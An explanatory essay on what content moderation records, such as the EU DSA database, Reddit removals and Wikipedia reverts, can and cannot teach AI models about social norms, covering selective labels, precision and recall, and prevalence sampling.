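# What platform enforcement records teach when they are used to train AI on social norms

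## Moderation decisions and the records they leave

Content moderation means finding posts, listings and accounts that break the law or a platform's own rules, and acting against them. The European Commission, which runs a public database of moderation decisions, counted about 3.8 billion of them from 367 platforms in one six-month period, 43% of them fully automated. Each decision leaves an enforcement record, which shows what the platform did to a post or account and, usually, which rule it applied.

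AI developers are interested in these records because a model that talks with the public needs some grasp of what people find acceptable, and human judgments on that question are expensive to collect. Platforms have already paid for a great many such judgments on real posts. How much a model can learn about social norms from the records depends on what they contain, which depends on the process that produced them.

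### One post, from publication to outside appeal

In an invented case, Marta belongs to a cycling group on a large social platform in the EU. Under a photo of a van blocking a bike lane, she writes, "Whoever left this here deserves four flat tyres." The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions and let users contest them, largely determines what happens next. The Council of the EU published the adopted text in 2022.

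When Marta posts, the platform stores her words, the time, her account and the thread. It doesn't record how the group reads her. A stranger who sees the line alone won't know, as the regulars do, that she exaggerates and that vans are a standing joke.

Most posts never get beyond this stage. The DSA imposes no general duty on platforms to monitor what users publish, so a post can stay up for years as never-reviewed content, meaning that no person or system has decided it is acceptable. Marta's post could still come to the platform's attention. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, might score every new post for incitement and send high-scoring posts to a review queue or remove them outright. Another user might report it. For material that a user believes to be illegal, the DSA prescribes a formal notice with an explanation, the exact location of the post, a statement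 of good faith and, in most cases, the sender's name and email address. A notice might also come from a trusted flagger, an organisation that a national regulator has recognised for its expertise in illegal content and whose notices platforms must prioritise. The platform can log the score, the report and its source, but not the dislike of a reader who scrolled on without reporting the post.

Suppose the software gives Marta's post a low score and the van's owner sends a notice. A reviewer compares the sentence with the platform's policy and chooses an outcome. The file now holds that outcome and the rule behind it, but probably not the reviewer's doubts, the other rule she considered, or whether she looked at the rest of the thread. If the reviewer had kept the post, it would have become approved content, which is much better evidence of acceptability than a post nobody looked at. The platform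 would have had to tell the van's owner about the decision, but it would not have had to file it publicly, because the EU database takes only restrictions.

In this case she removes it. She may have had milder options, since platforms also demote posts, put them behind an age limit, attach warning labels, stop payments or suspend accounts. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) examined 156 million early records and found that most platforms commonly removed rule-breaking posts, while others more often reduced their visibility. Anyone who sorts posts into "removed" and "kept" loses information, because the demoted posts have to go in one group or the other.

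Marta then receives a statement of reasons. The statement must give the platform's decision, the facts it relied on, whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative, how it used automation, which law or contract term it applied and why, and how she can appeal. Platforms don't have to provide a statement for deceptive bulk advertising or for removals ordered by a public authority. The platform also sends the statement, with personal data removed, to the Commission's database. The public version leaves out the appeal options because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they matter only to the person who received the statement.

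Marta has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. The van's owner would have had the same right if the reviewer had left the post up. Marta's complaint may be the first document in the file to mention the running joke, so an appeal can add context as well as a second decision. All of this stays inside the platform, and the public sees only totals: how many complaints came in, what they concerned and how many decisions the platform reversed.

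If the complaint fails, Marta can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. She can also go to that body without first complaining to the platform, and she can go to court at any stage. The certified body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case, but under the Council of the EU text it cannot impose a binding settlement. The platform might therefore leave the post down even if the body finds in Marta's favour. A data set that stores only the platform's final action would then label the post "removed", even though an independent reviewer thought it should stay.

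### The records a developer could obtain

A developer training a classifier needs examples that each contain an input and a label, which is the answer attached to that input. Here the input is the post, and the label is usually "removed" or "kept". The available records differ mainly in which of the two they supply.

A platform's internal data can hold both, along with the surrounding thread, the software's scores, user reports, approvals and appeals. Few outsiders see this data. The European Commission notes that the DSA requires the largest platforms to open certain data for research, but *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) cites investigations that found widespread hurdles in practice. A company training a commercial product cannot count on this access.

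Reddit consists of thousands of communities, each with volunteer moderators who write local rules on top of the site's own. Each community has a moderation log that records moderators' approvals and reversals as well as their removals. The approvals make these logs unusually valuable because they distinguish posts that a moderator chose to keep from posts that no moderator opened. Normally, only a community's own moderators can see its log, so a developer needs their cooperation.

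Archives can preserve the text of comments that moderators later remove. Pushshift, for example, copied Reddit comments soon after users posted them. Researchers could later compare the copies with the live site, where Reddit shows one placeholder for a comment that a moderator removed and another for a comment that the user deleted. This comparison recovers the text and shows that a moderator removed it, but usually not why, and it misses comments that disappeared before the archive copied them. The supply has also shrunk since Reddit severely restricted access to its data in 2023, a change that Trujillo and colleagues attribute in part to the unauthorised use of social media content to train generative AI.

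The EU database is by far the easiest to get but has the opposite gap, because it records decisions without the posts themselves. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists what a platform submits: the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, a category from a fixed list, the type and language of the content, the relevant dates, the source of the complaint, the use of automation, and up to 5,000 characters on the facts behind the decision. A platform could paraphrase the post in the free text but does not have to quote it. The sample record also has no field for the result of an appeal. For Marta's case, the database would show that a post in her language was removed under a rule about property damage, but it would not mention the tyres. It is also unclear how long the daily download files remain available, since the Commission's FAQ gives 18 months and its *Explore Data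 Overview* gives five years. Platforms report the data themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues found it partly inconsistent.

### What counts as a social norm

None of these records mentions social norms, so the term needs a definition before anyone can look for them there. The most useful definition for this purpose comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out, people follow a social norm because they hold two kinds of belief about their group. Empirical expectations are beliefs that enough others follow the rule in situations of this kind. Normative expectations are beliefs that enough others expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they do not. People's willingness to conform depends on these beliefs, so the norm disappears if the beliefs do.

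On Bicchieri's account, a member of a film forum follows a social norm if he keeps endings to himself because he sees others doing so and thinks they would resent a spoiler. If half the forum began to post endings and nobody minded, he would lose his reason to hold back. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm, because people do it whatever their neighbours do. Neither is a rule that people obey purely to escape a penalty, such as the encyclopedia's example of a ban on naked sunbathing at public beaches. Much the same is true of a user who avoids a certain word only to keep her account. Her behaviour is regular and a sanction backs it, but she is not following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

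These expectations can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases count as norms. Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can survive on false beliefs about what others want. A rival account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood requires that a significant share of the group really hold the attitude and that a significant share know this. On either view, neither a tally of behaviour nor a poll of private opinion is enough to establish a norm.

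### Norm, rule and decision

The word "removed" runs together three facts about Marta's post.

The group's members enjoy jokes about vans and don't expect each other to refrain from them, so the group has no norm against what she wrote.

A platform policy is a written rule. Company staff drafted the ban on encouraging property damage, and it applies to cyclists, van drivers and everyone else on the service. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) contrasts legal norms, which a state formally lays down with stated conditions and penalties, with social norms, which are often unspoken and have no clear date of origin. A platform policy is much closer to a legal norm, with a company in place of the state. Most enforcement records cite platform policy. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements of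 reasons from November 2023 and found that 99.8% relied on the platform's terms and 0.2% on illegality.

The last is the decision in this case. One reviewer read the sentence as encouragement, but another applying the same policy might have read it as a complaint and left it alone.

A group's norms, the written rules and the moderation decisions can each change without the others. The cyclists might despise a member who breaks a firm norm by sneering at beginners' bikes, but his posts would stay up because no written rule covers them. A reviewer might hit the wrong button and remove a post that breaks neither a norm nor a rule. Often, though, all three agree. A threat against a named person would appall the group, break the policy and be removed. Enforcement records carry some evidence about norms because of such cases, and the evidence ought to be stronger where the moderators belong to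 the community and wrote its rules themselves, as on Reddit.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a community publishes 10,000 posts in a month, and an all-knowing judge marks each one against a single written rule.

| | Broke the rule | Did not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Left up | 80 | 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all content that breaks the rule, whether or not anyone caught it (200 out of 10,000, or 2%). Precision is the share of removed items that did break the rule (120 out of 150, or 80%). Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the moderators removed (120 out of 200, or 60%).

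A developer who has only the enforcement record can see the totals on the right, 150 and 9,850, but not how each total splits between the columns. To estimate the split, somebody has to judge a sample of posts afresh, including posts that stayed up. If moderators reviewed only 400 posts that month and removed 150 of them, the label "kept" covers 250 posts they approved and 9,600 that nobody reviewed.

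The table also shows how a high score can mislead. A model that answers "kept" every time agrees with the record on 98.5% of posts but finds no violations. A model that reproduces the record perfectly would score 100% against it, yet still miss 80 of the 200 violations and wrongly flag 30 posts that broke no rule. The table's columns are based on the written rule. If the judge instead marked the same posts by whether they broke the community's norms, the counts would differ, and so would the precision and recall of the same 150 removals.

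### Predicting removals and training values

Many developers would use moderation decisions as labels to train a filter that estimates the probability that the platform would remove a post. The decisions are the right target for this purpose. If the platform removes jokes about flat tyres, a good filter flags them, and when the policy changes, the developer retrains it on newer decisions. The filter also reproduces the moderators' mistakes, but it has a clear prediction target.

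Developers can also use the same labels to train a general-purpose model's values, shaping what it will say, recommend or refuse in conversations that have nothing to do with the platform. One way is to train a scoring model on removed and kept posts, then adjust a chatbot until its answers score well. This turns "This platform removed the post in March under its property-damage rule" into "people should not say this". That step is sound only if the reviewer applied the rule correctly, the rule matches a norm, the norm holds beyond the group it came from, and the model ought to adopt it. Marta's post fails the second condition, so a chatbot trained on that label might scold a cyclist for a joke her whole group enjoys.

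Platforms remove a lot of content for reasons other than bad conduct. In the records that Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied, the most common category, at 49%, was content outside the scope of the platform's service, while illegal or harmful speech made up 28.5%. A moderation filter should learn both categories, because the platform acts on both. A developer teaching a model values would have to separate them first, or else keep the platform, rule and date attached to each label, so that the model learns who removed what without adopting the removal as its own standard.

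## How enforcement records have been used to teach models norms

### The case for the records

For a developer who wants to know what people find acceptable, enforcement records have advantages over hiring annotators, surveying users and reading a community's written rules.

Enforcement records are plentiful. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) used only Reddit's public data feed to collect 4.6 million comments that moderators removed over ten months.

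Enforcement records also come from real situations. A moderator usually knows the community, can read the rest of the thread and has to live with the members' reaction, while an annotator often sees one sentence from a stranger's conversation and has no stake in the answer. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that judgments by crowd workers or general-purpose language models probably differ from the criteria moderators apply.

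Above all, the records show what people act on, which can differ a good deal from what they write down. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) found that Reddit moderators never enforce most of their written rules. Moderators also enforce unwritten rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found signs that moderators of r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community, remove comments citing Wikipedia, although no written rule forbids them.

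Kim and colleagues measured how well several models predict comment removals. They used AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen removed comment above a randomly chosen kept one, where 0.5 is chance. ChatGPT scored 0.72 when the prompt named the community and 0.63 when it also included the community's official rules. BERT, a far smaller language model, scored 0.90 after training on each community's past removals.

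*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that prompting alone is still not enough, though newer models may need less help. The benchmark tested whether models could recognise the comments that 15 Reddit communities value. With plain prompting, the models missed over 80% of them. Adding the surrounding conversation improved the results but did not close the gap, and the researchers concluded that models need training data from the community itself. Because the benchmark tested comments that people liked, it supports the use of removals only indirectly.

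The records also provide evidence about the belief that others may punish a breach of a norm, which Bicchieri includes in normative expectations. Opinion polls rarely measure this belief.

### Learning norms by watching who gets punished

Newcomers to a group often learn its norms by seeing who gets told off. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built simulated agents that learn in a similar way. The agents use reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that earn more reward.

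In one game, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so everyone gets more to eat if the group settles on one colour. But half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent can zap a neighbour with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the target from the game for another 25 steps.

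Whenever one agent has another in range, the simulation records the scene and whether it zapped the other, and every agent receives the full list of records. Each agent uses the list to train its own classifier, which estimates the probability p that the group would punish the behaviour in a given scene. The training loss is −log p if there was a zap and −log(1 − p) if there wasn't, so confident wrong estimates are penalised heavily.

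The classifier then influences when the agent punishes others. An agent receives a bonus, α, for zapping when p is at least 0.5 and a penalty, β, for zapping when p is lower. It receives neither if it doesn't zap. In the main experiments, β was twice α. Agents get no direct reward for obeying, but they learn to obey because being zapped lowers their reward.

Over 20 runs, groups with this design planted more of a single colour than groups without it and earned more in total, even after subtracting losses from punishment. Agents zapped each other about as often, so the gain came from a change in whom they zapped. The design also helped in a second game, where agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

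Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that real records could serve the same purpose. For example, self-driving cars might adapt to a city's driving customs by learning from a shared database of honks. However, the simulation has several features that platforms lack.

The study's agents see every punishment. When each agent learned only from the punishments it had witnessed, the groups still beat the baseline but did worse than when agents saw them all. On a platform, most users never learn what moderators removed or why.

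The simulation also counts every decision not to punish as approval. This is reasonable in the game, because the list contains only cases where an agent had a target in range and could have fired. But on a platform, most posts that stay up have never been reviewed.

The game also makes misconduct easy to see. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted and turn grey when they eat, so a single image is enough to identify a freeloader. By contrast, Marta's joke about flat tyres looks like incitement to anyone who hasn't read the rest of the thread.

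The researchers had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps because, when they let it continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One explanation they offer is that punishment deters a behavior so well that the classifier gets no new examples of it and loses the ability to predict the group's disapproval. Platform records can miss norms for a similar reason. Chandrasekharan and colleagues point out that if a community has a firm norm against spoilers but nobody has ever posted one, its removals won't show the norm.

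Even when all the conditions hold, the agents can learn a bad norm. In some runs they settled on blue berries, which none of them preferred. If they happened to plant blue early on and to zap those who planted nothing, the classifier learned that pattern and later punishments maintained it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might learn only harmful or deeply unfair norms. Agents that learn from punishment learn whatever the group enforces, so a developer needs some other basis for deciding whether a model should adopt that norm.

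### The Reddit norms studies

Most later work on Reddit removals builds on the 2018 study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues. They copied comments as users posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed, which gave them 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded about 100,000 that were notices to users from AutoModerator, a bot that applies rules set by each community's moderators. They also discarded over a million replies to removed comments, since moderators often remove the replies along with the original. Limiting the set to English-language communities with at least 5,000 removals each left 2,831,664 comments from 100 communities.

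For each community, the researchers trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that were still up after a day. The classifiers had a modest average F1 score of 0.714. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. If the figure refers to the removed class, as F1 usually does, flagging every comment would score 0.667 on such an evenly split set, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

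In the next step, which was the original part of the method, the researchers ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million comments, whichever community each comment came from. Each result is a guess about whether a community's moderators would have removed the comment if someone had posted it there.

They then selected the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would have removed. A topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, sorted these into ten topics. Three annotators read ten typical comments from each topic and named the norm the comments broke. This produced eight "macro norms" that hold across most of Reddit. Five concern abuse: misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, verbal attacks on Reddit or its communities, and telling people they are too sensitive. The other three forbid pornographic links, criticism or abuse of moderators,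 and opposing views about Donald Trump.

The researchers repeated the exercise for groups of communities whose classifiers often agreed, and for four communities that resembled no others. This produced 21 norms shared within groups and 15 specific to single communities. Some communities remove comments that only say thank you, perhaps because such comments clutter long discussions. On r/askscience, where scientists answer questions, moderators remove personal anecdotes.

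The evidence that nearly every community enforces the eight macro norms is weaker than it appears. This matters because these norms are often the part of this work that most appeals to people training a general model, since a widely enforced norm seems safe to teach. No moderator confirmed that they would remove another community's comments. The agreement is between classifiers of modest accuracy, and it may partly reflect swear words that all of them learned to flag. The Trump norm is a particular problem because the forbidden view depends on the community. One community might remove comments praising him and another might remove comments attacking him, so a model trained on the pooled labels might learn to avoid the subject.

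How widely a norm is enforced is also a poor guide to its moral importance. Criticising moderators counts as a violation almost everywhere, while hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a separate norm violation in only one group of three communities. The method partly explains this, because it picked out comments that one group would remove and others would keep, and had already placed racist abuse among the macro norms. Still, a developer who taught a model only the most widely enforced norms would include deference to moderators and might leave out norms against some forms of contempt for minorities.

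Chandrasekharan and colleagues also use the word "norm" more loosely than Bicchieri does. They treat norms as the themes that emerge from moderators' removals, regardless of what members expect of one another. AutoModerator made some of those removals, and the researchers could not separate them from human decisions.

Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, released the removed comments, including over 40,000 labeled with one of the eight norms. They give the agreement threshold as 85 classifiers, rather than the 96 in the earlier paper. Developers should treat the norm labels with care because the topic model assigned them automatically, to the 5,000 or so comments that best fit each topic. A label therefore mostly indicates that a comment's vocabulary resembles that of the few examples the annotators read.

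The same line of research led to a moderation tool, described in *Crossmod* (2019), that combines classifiers trained on many communities' past decisions. Its designers interviewed 11 moderators and then tested the tool in a controlled simulation of conversations from two large communities.

### Adding reasons and other languages

The 2018 data record which comments moderators removed, but not why. Park and colleagues found reasons for removals in the replies Reddit moderators sometimes post to explain them. They searched moderators' recent comments in the 100,000 largest communities, kept the replies that cited a rule by number or quoted its text, and looked up the removed comments in the Pushshift archive.

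The NormVio dataset contains about 20,000 removed comments, each with the rule it broke, and 32,000 comments that stayed up in the same discussions. It covers some 3,200 communities. Another 21,000 removed comments were missing from the archive.

The rules cited for removals show that moderators do more than police abuse. Only 55% of the removals were for incivility or hate speech, and the rest were for spam, formatting, irrelevant posts and similar matters. Perspective, a widely used tool that scores comments for toxicity, missed 42% of the violations. The researchers' best model, which also considered the community, reached an F1 of 0.79, about 50% better than models that ignored context.

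NormVio's labels depend on how each community words its rules. In one example, a member of a gaming community called another a "stupid idiot". The moderator cited the rule on civility because the community had no separate rule on harassment. In another community, the same insult might count as harassment. NormVio also leaves out removals that moderators did not explain, which may differ from those they explained.

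Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, extended the approach beyond English. Over three weeks, they gathered 1.8 million comments from 56 Reddit communities, 48 of them English-speaking and the rest German, French or Spanish. They trained their models on English alone and used the other languages only for testing. The French test is especially limited because moderators removed only 0.23% of about 50,000 comments, or roughly 115.

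This dataset gives another reason not to treat a removal as a judgment that the comment was offensive. The researchers labelled a sample by hand and found that 72% of the removed comments were inoffensive. One of these, posted in a community for the video game series Halo, only expressed disappointment with a games console. On English comments, an existing classifier for offensive language predicted removals with an AUC of 0.61, and a model trained on the removals themselves reached only 0.67. Both classified each comment without the thread or the community's rules.

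The classifiers' errors show how much the text of a comment leaves unexplained. In a sample of 1,000 removed comments, both kinds of classifier classified 477 as acceptable. In a matching sample of 1,000 kept comments, both flagged 43, most of them highly offensive. Ye and colleagues describe these 43 as comments that moderators approved, and suspect bias. But they checked only whether the comments were still up, so the moderators may never have seen them.

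### What the classifiers learn to look for

A classifier can predict removals well while relying on clues unrelated to any norm. Kim and colleagues designed their study to expose those clues. They reused the 2016–17 removals, added kept comments from the same period and trained a separate model for each of 97 communities. During training, the software splits each comment into two pieces, scores each piece separately and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because the model learns to score pieces separately, it can also score a single word or phrase once trained.

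This makes it possible to compare communities phrase by phrase. In a fantasy football community, "should I use" scored high, probably because its rules restrict questions about a user's own team. On r/Games, the names of certain games and companies scored high. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of games companies, a pattern that would not be obvious from general rules about civility or quality.

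The most telling example involves the word "mod", short for moderator. The researchers used AI models to write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 community classifiers flagged all 50. Artificial wording may have contributed, so the researchers also checked real comments. In 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained "mod".

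That last figure is too high for Reddit as a whole because the dataset contains equal numbers of removed and kept comments, whereas Reddit moderators typically remove about 5%. At that rate, there would be nine removed comments for every nineteen kept, instead of nine for every one, so about 32% of comments that mention moderators would be removed. The word is still a strong signal of removal, but most comments that use it would stay up even in those communities.

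In a moderation filter, this error sends some harmless comments to review. The consequences are less predictable if a developer uses the same labels to shape a chatbot's values. The chatbot might learn to avoid discussing the people in charge, although many members of those communities would probably like to. Kim and colleagues warn that their models may have learned accidental patterns instead of the moderators' intentions.

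### Documented and proposed uses

Platforms train moderation software on their reviewers' decisions. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, states on a page last updated in November 2024 that it uses every decision by its human reviewers to train its enforcement technology. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) says that its AI teams start the process by building machine learning models.

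Meta now ranks cases for human review by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of which concerned minor or harmless posts, and Meta found that many of the resulting decisions did little to improve its software. The new system suits a company that wants to catch serious violations, but the recorded cases are not a random sample of all cases. Anyone who reused the decisions to study ordinary conduct would therefore see far too much of the worst behaviour, a distortion called a selection effect.

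Wikipedia is a similar example, with volunteers instead of paid reviewers. Its editors undo, or revert, changes they consider harmful. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) presents models that learn from past edits to predict whether an editor will revert a new one.

The closest documented case involving a general-purpose model also uses Wikipedia. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early training stage for a preference model, a model whose scores developers use to adjust a chatbot's answers. For one set of examples, the researchers searched Wikipedia's edit history for reverts of suspected vandalism. They paired the page before each revert with the page after it and labelled the restored version as better. They also used data from Reddit and from Stack Exchange, a network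 of question-and-answer sites.

A revert resembles a removal because someone judged a contribution unacceptable and undid it. But the reverted vandalism included misleading, false or irrelevant edits, so the examples teach a model at least as much about writing an accurate encyclopedia as about how to treat people.

The documented uses so far are training moderation classifiers and, in Anthropic's case, training on Wikipedia reverts. Meta's pages, the Anthropic paper and the Reddit studies report no case of a developer using takedowns, account bans or appeals to train a general model's values, though a developer may have done so or disclosed it elsewhere.

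*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for adapting language models to a community without asking anyone to label examples. It uses the comments that a community accepts, engages with and allows to stay up. A language model represents each text as a point in a mathematical space, where similar texts lie close together. According to the paper, accepted comments form dense clusters in this space, while rejected ones tend to fall in sparser areas. The method therefore treats the density around a possible answer as a sign of how well the community would receive it, and trains the model to prefer answers from denser areas. When the researchers checked density against labelled preferences, it predicted which of two responses the community preferred.

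The approach could save a lot of labelling, and it draws on what members welcome as well as what moderators reject. But it also assumes that someone was in a position to object to whatever stayed up. Vinitsky and colleagues could build that assumption into their game, but a platform cannot guarantee it. Density may also favour common kinds of comment, since an unusual comment that a community would have welcomed can lie in a sparse area simply because few people write that way.

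## Finding out what was never reviewed

Most posts labelled "kept" were never reviewed. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* counts them as accepted. How much harm this does depends on how many violations the platform missed and which kinds it tends to miss.

### How posts drop out of the record

Selection shapes enforcement records before anyone posts. People who know a community's norms tend to hold back what would offend, and banned users can't post.

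Software is best at finding violations that have a recognisable form. A simple rule can block links to a known pornographic site, but recognising sarcasm about another member takes a reader who has followed the thread. Software trained on past removals mostly finds posts like the ones moderators already caught, so it continues to miss the kinds they missed.

User reports fill only some of those gaps. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates how much of what its users see violates its policies. They note that users under-report many harms, partly because some people don't report content they went looking for. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. A group that enjoys cruel jokes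 about outsiders may likewise report few of them, even if the targets would strongly object.

The platform then chooses which posts its reviewers see. Meta's ranking favours the most serious cases. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a platform that builds training data by having a model label each video and automatically accepting the label if the model's score is very high or very low. People review the uncertain cases in between and check a sample of the rest. Human judgments from this platform would therefore overrepresent borderline cases.

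Finally, some decisions are missing from the data developers can get. The EU database, for example, leaves out approvals, so a post that a reviewer read and kept looks the same as one that nobody reviewed.

### The selective labels problem

Statisticians have studied this difficulty in other fields. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that selective labels arise when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A closely related problem in medicine is verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill, so accuracy figures based on those patients can mislead.

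*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Y is the outcome, X is the facts on file, and D = 1 marks cases where the decision let someone observe the outcome. A developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome given the facts, but the data supply only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same probability among cases with observed outcomes.

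In content moderation, Y is whether a post breaks the rule, and D = 1 if a person or system judged it. Moderation data are worse than court data in one respect. The file on a jailed defendant has an obvious blank where the outcome would be, whereas a typical moderation data set fills the blank with "kept". A model trained on such data learns a product of two probabilities:

P(removed | X) = P(judged | X) × P(removed | judged, X)

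Suppose a community's moderators remove 90% of the slurs and 90% of the veiled insults they see. They see 80% of the slurs, because software flags them, but only 10% of the veiled insults. The data set then labels 72% of slurs and 9% of veiled insults "removed". A model trained on it would learn that veiled insults are usually fine, although the moderators object to them just as much.

One remedy is to treat never-reviewed posts as unlabelled instead of acceptable. Methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples often use a propensity score. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines this score as the chance that a true positive with given features receives a label. If every slur and veiled insult in the example breaks the rule, the score is 0.72 for slurs and 0.09 for veiled insults. A developer who knew these scores could give each removed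 veiled insult eight times the weight of a removed slur. But the enforcement record doesn't include them, and estimating them usually requires fresh judgments on posts that stayed up.

Differences between moderators can also help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case one person leaves unlabelled might have received a label from another. If posts reach moderators roughly at random, a developer can compare moderators who act often with those who rarely do. The comparison gives no information about posts that never enter anyone's queue.

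Correction is harder when moderators know things that the data set omits, such as a running joke or a user's history. The data may then support only a range of answers, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows for decision-makers such as judges. Testing has the same weakness as training because the test data come from the decision system that the developer hopes to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

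### Calculating recall

Recall measures how much of the rule-breaking content the platform removed. The number of correct removals is the number of removals times their precision. The number of violations is the total number of posts times their prevalence. Therefore:

recall = (removals × precision) ÷ (total posts × prevalence)

For the community of 10,000 posts described earlier, this gives (150 × 0.8) ÷ (10,000 × 0.02), or 0.6.

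A platform can count its posts and removals, and it can estimate precision by having people recheck a sample of removed posts. Prevalence is harder to estimate because people also have to judge posts that stayed up.

Suppose a platform publishes 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% break a rule, and moderates them with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. The platform correctly removes 5,200 of the 10,000 violations. Those 5,200 make up 96% of all removals, so it removes about 5,417 posts, about 217 of them wrongly. The other 4,800 violations stay up among roughly 994,600 posts labelled "kept".

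The "kept" label is correct for 99.5% of the posts that carry it, so a developer who reviewed 1,000 of them at random would find only about five violations. But 48% of all violations are wrongly labeled "kept". A flawless detector would flag all 10,000 violations, and 4,800 of those flags would count as false alarms when scored against the record, for a measured precision of 52%. The misses harm training most if they cluster, as with the veiled insults, because then almost every example of one kind of violation is labeled "kept".

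The result also depends heavily on the prevalence estimate. With the same number of correct removals, recall would be 26% if 2% of posts broke the rule and 87% if only 0.6% did.

### Estimating violations with a stratified sample

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to draw posts at random and have people judge them. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many posts people would have to judge for the estimate to fall within 20% of the true figure with 95% confidence. The number is about 1,500 if 5.9% of posts are violations, 9,500 if 1% are, and 96,000 if 0.1% are. In the worked example, 0.48% of the kept posts break the rule, so the same formula gives almost 20,000.

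Stratified sampling can reduce the work. Wei and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. A classifier scores every visible post for how likely it is to break the rule.
2. Researchers rank the posts by score and divide them into equal-sized groups, called strata.
3. Annotators judge a small pilot sample from each stratum to find out how mixed it is.
4. Researchers give more of the remaining annotations to the mixed strata. A stratum where nearly every post is acceptable, or nearly every post breaks the rule, needs fewer.
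5. They multiply each stratum's violation rate by its share of all posts and add up the results.

Suppose 3.9% of the top-scoring tenth of posts and 0.1% of the rest break the rule. The overall rate is 0.1 × 3.9% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.48%. If annotators judged 1,000 posts from each part and researchers pooled the results without weighting them, they would get 2%, more than four times the true rate.

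Because people make every final judgment, a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias it. Wei and colleagues tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites, using a simple keyword filter as the moderation system. The filter caught only 33% of toxic comments, although it classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly. The best version of stratified sampling needed about half as many annotations as random sampling to estimate how much toxicity remained.

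Language models have since made frequent measurement affordable. At Pinterest, a language model labels a weighted random sample every day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review according to Dobi and colleagues. This works only if the model rarely flags acceptable content. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model also flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of what it flags is a false detection. In general:

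measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Here r is the labelling model's own recall and f is the share of acceptable content it wrongly flags. If r were 0.9 and f were 0.5% in the worked example, the measured prevalence would be 1.4% instead of 1%, and the platform's recall would seem to be 37% instead of 52%. Researchers can correct the estimate if they first measure r and f against human judgments.

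Pinterest also counts views instead of posts, so its prevalence figure is the share of views that go to violating content. This is a good measure of what users encounter, but a platform could score well by removing a few viral violations and ignoring thousands that hardly anyone sees. Those thousands would still enter a training set as "kept".

### Violations that stayed up on Reddit

Moderators missed most violations, according to the largest published measurement of this kind on Reddit, *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022). The researchers used the eight macro norms from the 2018 Reddit study and 97 of its 100 communities. They broadened two of the norms, including the one about Donald Trump, which became a norm against inflammatory political claims from either side.

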